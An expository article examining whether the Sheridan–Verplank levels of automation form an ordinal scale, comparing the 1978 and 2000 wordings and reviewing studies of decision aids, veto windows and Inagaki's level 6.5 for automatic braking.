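# Whether levels of automation form an ordinal scale

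## The ten levels and what it takes to rank them

The Sheridan–Verplank scale lists ten ways a human and a computer can divide the work of making a decision and carrying it out. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in 1978. Its ten levels of automation run from level 1, where the human does all or nearly all of the work, to level 10, where the computer acts by itself and need not tell anyone. It became a standard reference in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and writers on aviation, robotics and oil production still reprint it.

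Because the levels are numbered, researchers have often treated them as amounts. They call a system at level 7 more automated than one at level 4, which assumes that the levels form an ordinal scale, or rank order. Some also use the number in statistical analyses as they would a temperature or a dose, which often assumes more than a rank order. Whether either assumption holds depends on what the ten levels describe and on what a ranking is.

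### The undersea report and its table

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that a person operates from a distance, here to search under water, recover objects and handle things with the arm. Human divers were reaching the limit of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied undersea jobs alone. The alternative was supervisory control, in which a human gives instructions, lets the computer carry them out for a while, watches, and steps in if something goes wrong. The levels described the options between manual control and full autonomy.

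*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes much in the 1978 table that later copies leave out. The table ran to three pages, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so each level described one decision rather than a whole machine. Beside each description, one column listed what the human does and another listed what the computer does, with arrows showing which act led to which. The acts were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. A footnote allowed for other variations. Sheridan remarked years later, in a line the paper quotes, that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

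Most readers know the list in a shorter wording, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. Here are the 1978 descriptions, slightly condensed, beside the 2000 ones:

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement | The computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions |
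| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The computer offers a complete set of decision or action alternatives |
| 3 | The computer helps determine the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and implements it if the human approves | The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves |
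| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and necessarily tells the human what it did | The computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if the human asks | The computer informs the human only if asked |
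| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did if it decides to | The computer informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | The computer does the whole job if it decides that the job should be done, and tells the human if it decides to | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human |

### Where the wordings differ

In the 1978 wording of level 1, the human makes every decision and then hands the job to the computer to carry out. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases the level this way. So does PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, in its article *Levels of automation*, where the first row leaves the "actual operation" to the machine. In the 2000 wording, the computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and carries it out.

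Johnson and colleagues read even the 1978 row as work without automation, because in that row the human gets the options, selects the action and starts it. The two readings are compatible if starting an action means giving the order and implementing it means doing the physical work.

A system that T. L. Brooks was building in the same MIT laboratory shows the difference. The operator keyed in a string of commands, for instance to take a nut off a bolt, and pressed a button, and the computer drove the arm through the sequence. This is roughly level 1 in the 1978 wording, but it fits no level in the 2000 wording. It can't be level 1 because the computer carries out actions, and it can't be anything higher because the computer neither proposes nor chooses those actions. A hand crank with no computer attached is level 1 in the 2000 wording but below every level on the 1978 list.

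The top row changed as well, so the step from level 9 to level 10 differs between the two versions. In 1978 the computer decides whether the job should be done at all at level 10 but not at level 9, while its discretion over what to tell the human is the same at both levels. In the 2000 wording, the explicit change at level 10 is that the computer ignores the human. "Decides everything" may also cover the choice of whether to act, but only by implication. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* credits Sheridan with another version, in which the computer in the top row selects and executes the task and decides whether to tell the human. Both columns of the table above put that system at level 9.

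The definition of level 3 has changed even more. In the 1978 list, the computer adds a recommendation to the options, while in the 2000 list it removes most of them. In *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, the computer "prioritizes" the alternatives, which puts them in order without necessarily hiding any. That list has nine rows because Sheridan dropped the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the human. The PetroWiki list has eight rows and separates a human who asks the computer for options (row 2) from a computer that suggests them (row 3), a distinction absent from the 2000 wording.

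A claim that the levels are in order has to be about one particular wording of them. In the literature since 2000, a level number given without its wording usually refers to the newer wording.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

In a 1946 article in *Science*, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes can be made to their numbers without losing any of the information in them.

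On a nominal scale the numbers only name things, like the numbers on football shirts. Any renumbering will do so long as different things keep different numbers. An ordinal scale gives a rank order. The hardness scale for minerals is one: a mineral with a higher number scratches a mineral with a lower one, but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 9 and 10. One may replace 1, 2, 3 with 1, 5, 100, since that keeps the order. On an interval scale differences have meaning too, as with degrees Celsius, and the only permitted change is to multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant:

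x′ = ax + b, with a > 0.

That is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. (Stevens had a fourth type, the ratio scale, which adds a true zero, as with length.)

The type of scale limits which statistics are meaningful. Counting cases makes sense on any scale, but a median, the middle value, requires at least an order, and a mean requires equal intervals. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal numbers and often learn something from it, so his rule is more useful as a warning than as a ban.

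The variant lists illustrate the warning. Suppose group A has one system in the bottom row, one that acts when the human approves, and one in the top row, while all three systems in group B act when the human approves. The top row is 10 on the 2000 list, 9 on Sheridan's 2014 list and 8 on PetroWiki's, but approval is row 5 on all three.

| List | Mean level, group A | Mean level, group B | Median of each group |
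|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 wording, ten rows | 5.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Sheridan, nine rows | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| PetroWiki, eight rows | 4.7 | 5 | 5 |

On average, Group A is more automated under the first list, equally automated under the second, and less automated under the third, although the systems have not changed. The medians do not change. If level numbers are ranks, dropping a row and renumbering is harmless, and the means should never have been compared. If they are amounts, at most one of the three lists gives the correct amounts.

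Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, grants that the levels are imperfect and that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria, but says they helped engineers picture the range of possible designs and gave them a language for discussing it. These uses need only a nominal scale, because they don't depend on the order of the levels.

### What a ranking requires

Ranking systems by automation requires the relation "at least as automated as" to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two systems x and y, x is at least as automated as y, or y is at least as automated as x, or both, in which case they tie. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as automated as y and y is at least as automated as z, x is also at least as automated as z.

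For a finite set, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for an ordinal scale. When they hold, we can number the systems so that a more automated system always gets a higher number and tied systems get the same number. When completeness fails, no numbering can represent the relation faithfully, because any two numbers can be compared, so the numbering would rank or tie systems that the relation leaves uncompared.

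Completeness may fail whenever systems differ in more than one respect. Each of these respects is a dimension, and a system's profile is the list of its values on every dimension. One system dominates another if it is at least as automated on every dimension and more automated on at least one. Two systems are incomparable if each is more automated than the other on some dimension.

Johnson and colleagues supply a good case, although they built it for another purpose. To fit all the human's and computer's acts into one diagram, they took the 1978 level 6 and added the reporting rule from level 8. The result is a computer that selects an action, gives the human time to stop it, and afterwards reports only on request. They considered this a fair use of the original, given its footnote about variations. Compare the hybrid with its neighbours on two dimensions, the human's chance to stop the action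 and the report afterwards. Score 0 for a chance to stop and 1 for none, then 0 for an automatic report and 1 for a report on request:

| System | Chance to stop | Report afterwards | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6 with an automatic report | yes | automatic | (0, 0) |
| The hybrid | yes | on request | (0, 1) |
| Level 7 | no | automatic | (1, 0) |
| Level 8 | no | on request | (1, 1) |

Level 8 dominates the other three. The hybrid and level 7 each dominate level 6. But level 7 gives the human less chance to intervene than the hybrid does, while the hybrid gives the human less information than level 7 does, and so the two are incomparable. (The scoring counts a less forthcoming computer as a more automated one, which the order of rows 7 to 9 also presupposes. One could dispute it.)

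The hybrid and level 7 are incomparable, which is different from being tied. If they were tied, any system more automated than level 7 would also be more automated than the hybrid. This doesn't follow when they are incomparable. Suppose a system gives the human no chance to stop an action and automatically sends a shorter report than level 7 does. This system dominates level 7, but if its report still tells the human more than a report on request would, it is incomparable with the hybrid.

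Dominance is always transitive but often incomplete. Calling a system more automated if it is ahead on most dimensions lets us compare any two systems, allowing for ties, but the resulting ranking may not be transitive. For example, suppose three systems are scored from 1 to 3 on three dimensions, with X at (1, 2, 3), Y at (2, 3, 1) and Z at (3, 1, 2). Y is ahead of X on the first and second dimensions, Z is ahead of Y on the first and third, and X is ahead of Z on the second and third, so none of the three can be ranked highest.

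Adding up weighted scores for each dimension always produces a ranking, but the order depends on the weights, which are hard to choose. With equal weights, the hybrid ties with level 7. If reporting counts double, the hybrid ranks higher, and if the chance to stop counts double, level 7 does. Johnson and colleagues ask whether starting an action is worth more than telling someone about it, and answer that it probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the news is. If so, the weights and the ranking change from task to task.

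Cummings's view that the scale is mainly about authority, such as who makes the final decision, offers a possible reply. If only authority matters, level 7 outranks the hybrid, because the human can no longer stop the action. But levels 7, 8 and 9 would then tie, because they differ only in what the computer tells the human.

### Rows, systems and steps

The question of whether the levels are ordinal can mean whether the ten rows are in order, whether every real system has a place in that order, or whether the steps between rows are equal. People often confuse these questions, and their answers can differ.

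The ten levels are usually read as being in order. Authors who reprint the list often write "high" beside level 10 and "low" beside level 1, as Johnson and colleagues observe. Sheridan's statement that much research favours some intermediate level of automation also presupposes an order. Johnson and colleagues doubt that there is one. In their example, a computer only fetches options, which seems a modest role, but it filters them before they reach a human who has no other way of learning what the options are. The computer may then hold more power than the human who selects. Settling the question requires comparing all 45 pairs of levels on every dimension that changes between them.

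Even if the ten levels were perfectly ordered, real systems might not fit into that order. In the example above, level 6 with an automatic report, level 7 and level 8 form a sequence in which each dominates the one before. The hybrid ranks above the first and below the last, but it can't be ranked against level 7, so there is no basis for calling it level 6.5 or level 7.5.

Real systems also perform many steps, whereas the 1978 table covered one. Johnson and colleagues point to the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The cars were fully autonomous on the course but might have been far from fully autonomous on a trip to fetch groceries. Some entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous for the contest but fully autonomous for the smaller task of following an empty road,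 and almost any machine would reach the top of the scale if its task were defined narrowly enough.

A machine's placement also depends on what "autonomous" means. A level 6 machine is in the middle of the scale by number. The hybrid is fully autonomous if the word means doing all the task work without help, but it has no autonomy if the word means acting on its own initiative, because it waits for a human to request the work. A researcher can still place the machine, but has to fix the task and the sense of the word first, and two researchers who fix them differently will disagree about the same machine.

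Equal spacing between levels is a further requirement. Even if the levels were in order and every system fit one of them, moving from level 5 to level 6 could take far more control away from the human than moving from level 8 to level 9. Neither wording of the list gives a distance between levels.

How much of this a researcher needs depends on the analysis. An experimenter might use level as an independent variable, setting operators to work at different levels and counting their errors. If the experimenter treats three levels as separate designs and asks which produced the fewest errors, the levels need only names. To report that errors rise with the level, the experimenter needs the levels to be in order. Fitting a straight line and reporting the number of extra errors per level requires equal steps as well. A meta-analyst, who statistically pools the results of many separate studies,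 has to place systems from many laboratories on a single ranking, including some whose builders never had the list in mind. Often that ranking is by degree of automation, which combines the level with the stage of information processing that the machine takes over. An experimenter can choose systems that match the rows, but a meta-analyst has to take the systems that other people tested. If two of those systems are incomparable, there is no correct order to enter in the data.

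## Levels 1 to 4: who generates the options and who selects

At levels 1 to 4 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the human makes the final decision, and nothing happens until the human acts. The levels differ in the help the computer gives before that decision. In the 2000 wording, the computer begins generating options at level 2 and does more of the selecting at levels 3 and 4.

### One diversion at four levels

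Suppose an airliner can't land at its destination because of a storm, and six other airports are within reach.

| Level | What the computer produces | What the pilots see | What the pilots still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Their own charts, weather reports and fuel figures | Which airports are candidates, and which one to fly to |
| 2 | A list of all six airports | Six airports | Which of the six to fly to |
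| 3 | A list of six, cut to three | Three airports | Which of the three to fly to, unless they look further |
| 4 | A list of six, cut to one | One airport | Whether to fly there and, if not, where else |

At level 1, the pilots search for airports and choose one. At levels 2 to 4, the computer does the search. It gives the pilots all six airports to choose from at level 2, but discards three of them at level 3 and five at level 4.

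Real aids can fit two levels at once. Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested four versions of a diversion aid on 32 professional pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024). The baseline version had no AI and served as the unaided condition, but it was already at level 2 because it displayed a table of the surrounding airports, with their weather, their runways and the fuel the aircraft would have left on arrival. Another version sorted the table and marked up to three recommended airports. This narrowed the choice, as at level 3, but the pilots could still see every airport, as at level 2.

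### Two dimensions in four rows

Generation and selection are separate dimensions if a designer can change either one without changing the other. Across levels 2 to 4, selection varies while the computer generates all the options. Selection could also vary while the human generates the options. For example, the pilots could enter three airports they know well, and the computer could rank them or pick the best.

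| | Computer does not select | Computer narrows the options | Computer picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human generates the options | Level 1 | No row | No row |
| Computer generates the options | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who later drew up a scale of their own, treated generating and selecting as separate roles.

Levels 1 to 4 are in order on these two dimensions, since each level dominates the one before. But no level describes a computer that picks the best of the airports the pilots proposed. Such a computer does more selecting and less generating than a level 2 or level 3 system, so it can't be ranked against either. It ranks above level 1 and below level 4 but has no fixed place between them.

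Aids that neither generate options nor select among them are common. A computer can work out how much fuel the pilots' plan would use, or warn that the runway they have chosen is wet. In the version of the diversion aid that Zhang and colleagues call continuous support, the computer highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and recommended nothing. Tim Miller's proposal, *Evaluative AI*, would likewise have the computer help people weigh their own hypotheses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a piece of material. One group received the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, while another explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation.

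Such aids don't fit level 1 in the 2000 wording, because the computer gives assistance, or level 2, because it offers no alternatives. Evaluating a plan is another task the computer may do in any cell of the grid.

### Whether one suggestion is more automation than a full list

The order of levels 2 to 4 depends on the idea that a computer offering one airport has done more than a computer offering six. In one sense it has, because it has discarded five candidates the pilots would otherwise have had to weigh. But the pilots also know less, because they can't see which airports the computer rejected or whether the second-best was nearly as good.

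At level 4, the computer saves the pilots the whole comparison if they accept its suggestion. If they reject it, they must search for another airport themselves, as at level 1, whereas at level 2 they would still have five more to choose from. If pilots often reject the suggestions, a level 4 computer may therefore do less of the job than a level 2 computer that only lists airports.

Whether this upsets the order depends on how one scores the display of options. If a computer that shows less counts as more automated, as the order of levels 7 to 9 requires, level 4 is more automated than level 2 in both selection and display. If showing the options counts as work the computer does for the pilots, level 4 is more automated in selection but less automated in display, so the two levels are incomparable. The first scoring preserves the order, but it oddly implies that adding a button to reveal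 the five rejected airports would make a level 4 system less automated, even though the computer would calculate the same things as before.

Level 3 is also ambiguous, because a computer that "narrows the selection down to a few" may be recommending those few or preventing the human from choosing anything else. St. John, who studied a decision aid for naval air warfare, described the risk that tailoring the list to each type of aircraft, which shortens it and reduces clutter, may confine the officer to too few responses. If the pilots must choose one of the three airports on the screen, level 3 restricts them more than level 4 does, because at level 4 they can refuse the suggestion and fly anywhere.

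### Suggested routes and sketched routes

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten had a sketching tool. They drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten also had a route finder, which on request produced the shortest route within the limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each problem appeared. All 30 worked through the same four cases in the same order.

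Of the three designs, the sketching tool matches no row of the scale, because it evaluates routes that the human generates. The other two are both level 4 because each offers a single route, but they differ in whether the pilot has to ask for it.

The second case favoured the computer. A route north of the storm had tailwinds, and a route south of it had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind display. Nine of the ten with the route finder went north, as did all ten who received automatic suggestions.

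In the third case the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. One pilot in the sketching group chose that route, as did three with the route finder and four with automatic suggestions. With ten pilots in each group, chance could easily produce a gap between one and four (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30), so these numbers alone are weak evidence that the suggestion misled anyone.

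The pilots' behaviour in this case is also evidence against blind trust. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions worked out alternatives in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched routes and three of those with the route finder. Several of the nine then rejected the western route because of turbulence late in the flight and fell back on the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might grow.

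The first case, where every route the pilots chose was reasonable, is better evidence that the design changed how they thought. Sketching a route leg by leg made pilots zoom in on the point where it turned towards the destination. There they saw how close the route came to the storm, and some asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten pilots who sketched routes stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Of the 20 pilots who could get a ready-made route, 18 took it, mostly after looking at the national map.

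As a remedy, Layton and colleagues proposed having the computer show the best route on each side of the storm and let the pilot compare them, which amounts to level 3. They thought this would keep pilots involved, but warned that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, separated information from advice more directly. People identifying aircraft received information about each aircraft's status, a recommendation about what to do, or both. The groups did about equally well when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance fell most among people who had only the recommendation. A recommendation is level 4, but the scale has no level for status information, so this experiment, too, compares a level with something outside the scale.

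The diversion study gives a reason to treat the two forms of help as complementary. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support led pilots to think more about matters the system did not cover, and that pilots decided faster when they had recommendations as well. The combined version does everything the other two do, but it would have the same number on the scale as the version with recommendations alone.

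### Sets of options and single recommendations

In recent experiments with AI decision aids, people did not do steadily better or steadily worse as the computer went from giving a full list of options (level 2) to a short list (level 3) to one suggestion (level 4). Performance therefore did not follow the order of the levels.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step the player put out one burning tile on a ten-by-ten map. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only tiles whose score, after a small random boost, was within a margin ε of the best. The player could choose any burning tile when ε was 1, and usually only the agent's top-scoring tile when ε was 0.

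Players did best with ε at about 0.1. Their average result, which counted the tiles lost to fire, was 29.65% better than that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent alone. The researchers tried about 45 values of ε, and picking the best one probably overstates its advantage a little. Still, the difference in performance between a short list and the full set is large, and performance peaked between the two extremes.

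The extremes correspond only loosely to levels. The map already shows every burning tile, so a computer that listed them all would add nothing, and levels 1 and 2 would be the same. Generating options does matter in flight planning, where good routes are hard to find. At the other extreme, a player with one permitted tile can't refuse it, so the human no longer selects and the computer has more control than it does at level 4.

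Image labelling allows a closer comparison between levels 3 and 4. A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. To make one, researchers run a model on images whose labels they know, and work out how much of the model's probability a list must include to catch the right label in, for example, 95% of cases. They then apply that cutoff to new images. If the new images are like the old ones, then on average

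P(right label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted error rate, 0.05 in this example. The set grows when the model is unsure.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label 16 images each, with 1,000 labels to choose from. A quarter had no AI help, and the others saw the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal set. Everyone could still search for another label. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with the conformal set. The results differed greatly between kinds of image. The researchers had corrupted most of the images with effects such as blur or frost, and classed them all as easy or hard by how well the model did on them.

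| Images | Conformal set (level 3) | Top ten labels (level 3) | Top label (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, easy | 79.5% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Uncorrupted, hard, smaller sets | 74.2% | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 45.1% | 36.3% | 16.9% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 51.1% | 30.1% | 40.9% |

The single label did best on the easy images and worst in the next two rows. In the first three rows, the 95% intervals for the conformal set and the single label don't overlap. In the last row, the single label falls between two displays that both count as level 3.

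These results depend largely on whether the right label was on the screen. In the third row, the model's top label was wrong for every image, while the top ten labels included the right one for 60% of images and the conformal set for 90%. People with no help reached 23.6% accuracy on those images, better than people who saw only the wrong top label. Shortening a model's list can never make it more likely to contain the right label, so this drawback is inherent in narrowing. Long lists have drawbacks too. The conformal sets for hard corrupted images averaged 30 labels in the third row and 91 in the fourth, too many to count as "a few", and people often missed the right label even when it was listed.

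Two short lists can also contain the right answer equally often but differ in how much they help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people were 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists on all three tasks. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated how unsure the model was. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, found that sets improved cardiologists' readings of ECGs, particularly in complex cases and among those with less than ten years' experience. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes several strategies for using a set, but argues that theory does not fully define the best one.

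Radiologists did no better with a list from an AI than with a single answer in a study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of the 101 radiologists received 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
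|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong. Radiologists who saw the list count as following a wrong diagnosis if they gave the first of the five when it was wrong. They did this far more often than radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis. If seeing alternatives made people more critical, we would expect the opposite. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete list, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and some of these cases differed between formats.

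Only the step-by-step format clearly improved on working without AI. That format and the plain single diagnosis are both level 4, yet the results of radiologists using them differed by 7.2 points. The difference between the plain diagnosis and the list, which is level 3, was 2.5 points.

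## Levels 5 to 7: who starts the action and how long the human has to stop it

At level 4, the computer suggests an action and leaves the human to carry it out. From level 5 upwards, the computer carries out the action it has selected. The human's approval starts the action at level 5, the end of a waiting period starts it at level 6, and the computer's own decision starts it at level 7.

### What happens when the human does not respond

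Suppose the airliner's computer has picked an airport for the diversion and can enter the new route into the autopilot itself.

| Level | Rule | If the pilots do not respond | How the pilots can prevent the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The route changes if the pilots approve | The old route stays | By not approving |
| 6 | The route changes after a countdown unless the pilots cancel | The route changes when the countdown ends | By cancelling in time |
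| 7 | The route changes at once, and the computer reports it afterwards | The route has already changed | They can't, though they may be able to change it back |

Pilots who answer promptly get the route they want at both level 5 and level 6. The two levels differ only when the pilots don't answer, because silence counts as a refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. At level 7, the system acts without waiting for an answer.

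Human factors researchers call the level 5 rule management by consent. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the automation may start actions on its own and the human steps in only if something looks wrong. Level 7 is also management by exception if the human can still reverse the action.

Silence at level 5 blocks the proposed action, but it doesn't necessarily put the human in charge of the task. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, describe a case from an expressway in the Tokyo area. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, was trying out a car that helped to steer itself within its lane, and was gripping the wheel as a tense driver might. The computer inferred from the forces on the wheel that he was not actively driving. It announced that it would hand the steering back in a few seconds, and then did so. Inagaki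 missed the message and expected the car to follow the next bend, but it went straight and crossed the lane boundary.

The computer handed over the steering at level 6. If it had asked for permission first, as at level 5, it would have kept steering when Inagaki stayed silent. The level here describes the decision to hand over, so a higher level led to less automation of the steering.

### The length of the veto window

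At level 6, the human has a veto window, the time in which to stop an action before the computer carries it out. The 1978 list gives its length only as "plenty of time", and the 2000 list only as "a restricted time".

As an illustration, suppose the time a person needs to notice the announcement, judge it and press cancel is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds. The chance of intervening within a window of w seconds is then

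P(intervene in time) = 1 − e^(−w/10).

| Veto window | Chance of intervening in time |
|---|---|
| None (level 7) | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 18% |
| 10 seconds | 63% |
| 30 seconds | 95% |

A system that gives the human two seconds to stop an action is close to level 7, and one that gives 30 seconds is close to level 5, yet both are level 6. The two systems are 77 percentage points apart, while the two-second system is only 18 points from level 7.

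The formula overstates how often people can intervene in short windows, because it allows some people to react almost instantly. It also assumes that everybody eventually notices the announcement. If one announcement in ten goes unnoticed, people can intervene in 86% of cases with a 30-second window, and in no more than 90% however long the window is. At level 5, the computer never carries out a proposal that nobody noticed. A longer window therefore brings level 6 closer to level 5 but doesn't make them the same.

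Windows are easy to rank by length, with a shorter window counting as more automation. But a fast operator is more likely than a slow one to intervene within the same window. With a 10-second window and a mean reaction time of 30 seconds, the human can intervene in 28% of cases, compared with 81% for a five-second window and a mean of three seconds. Window length and the human's chance of stopping the action each give a complete ranking, but the second system is more automated by the first measure and less automated by the other.

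The time a human has to respond varies a great deal between real tasks. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system advises the pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and that they should respond within five seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact.

A machine's level can depend on what the human does. Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and pulls up automatically if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, places this system at level 6. In his 2005 paper, the system stays at level 4 if the pilot responds to the warning and rises to level 6 otherwise. The first classification is based on the rule built into the machine, and the second on what happened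 on a particular flight.

### Inagaki's level 6.5

In 1997, Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added a level between 6 and 7. At level 6.5, the computer "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do". The human learns of the action as it begins but has no chance to veto it. Inagaki (2018) describes it in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation") as an important level that had been missing from the list.

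The new level was meant to address two problems. Level 6 gives the human time to veto an action, but some emergencies leave no time for a veto. At level 7, the computer reports only after acting, so the human may not understand why the car is suddenly braking or the aircraft is climbing. Researchers call this an automation surprise.

Inagaki and colleagues tested the timing in a computer simulation. A car on cruise control follows another at 100 km/h, and the car in front brakes at 0.4 g, or 0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity. The cruise control's ordinary brake manages only 0.2 g. After one second of ordinary braking, the computer recognises that this is not enough, and what it does next depends on the level:

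- At level 4, it warns the driver to brake.
- At level 6, it warns the driver and brakes at 0.4 g if the driver has not responded within two seconds.
- At level 6.5, it warns the driver and brakes at 0.4 g at the same moment.

The simulated drivers became less attentive after a run of smooth automatic braking and more attentive after a close call. The researchers ran each combination of conditions 5,000 times. With 80 metres between the cars, there were no collisions at level 6 or level 6.5. The table gives the number of collisions at 50 metres for drivers whose attention dropped after every ten smooth events.

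| Close calls among earlier braking events | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,478 | 1,280 | 0 |
| 20% | 41 | 36 | 0 |

In every row, the number of collisions at level 6 equals the number of runs in which the driver panicked or was too inattentive to respond, and the computer waited two seconds without getting an answer.

The two-second delay was only slightly too long. Given the simulation's speeds and braking rates, a car whose driver does nothing needs about 150 metres to stop after the wait. It has about 148, counting the 50-metre gap and the distance the car in front covers while stopping. A window of 1.8 seconds would have been short enough. Inagaki and colleagues doubt that shortening the window is always a solution, because people need time to understand a warning. In their simulation even the most alert drivers took at least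 1.35 seconds to brake, so with a one-second window no driver could have acted before the computer did. Such a system would in effect operate at level 6.5, although its rule places it at level 6.

These results support immediate braking, but they don't show whether announcing it helps. Level 7 would have had no collisions either, because it brakes at the same moment as level 6.5. The researchers left it out of the simulation because a driver who is told about the braking only afterwards may not realise what is going on. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how drivers react. In a separate experiment, 20 students in a driving simulator took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake before they had a warning system and 1.29 seconds once they were used to correct warnings. When a warning then failed to come, they took 2.63 seconds. That supports the assumption that reliable automation makes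 people slower to act on their own, although nobody in this experiment had automatic emergency braking.

The simulated computer never braked for a danger that wasn't there. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) presents a model that includes such errors. In this model, a warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger and the driver then responds, whereas automatic braking requires only the detection, so it prevents at least as many accidents. A false detection is equally likely with either design but does more harm with automatic braking, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

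Errors also affect whether people accept a computer they can't overrule. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999), people rated their trust in automation that took safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was always right, but tended to fall when it was highly reliable but occasionally wrong. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and it was correct. Itoh and colleagues concluded that operators need good situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing and why, to accept automation with this much authority. An announcement might help, but the study did not compare level 6.5 with level 7.

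### What an extra row shows

You can add a level between two others on an ordinal scale, just as you could add a mineral between two of the standard ones on the hardness scale. Numbering the new level 6.5 means only that it comes after 6 and before 7, not that it is halfway between them.

| Level | Can the human stop the action before it starts? | When does the human learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes, during the veto window | Before it starts |
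| 6.5 | No | As it starts |
| 7 | No | Afterwards |

If later notice counts as more automation, level 6.5 dominates level 6, and level 7 dominates level 6.5. The new level therefore has a definite place in the order, unlike the earlier hybrid that allowed a veto but reported only on request. It also shows that the step from level 6 to level 7 combines two changes, since a designer can remove the veto without delaying the notice. Other levels may still be missing from the list.

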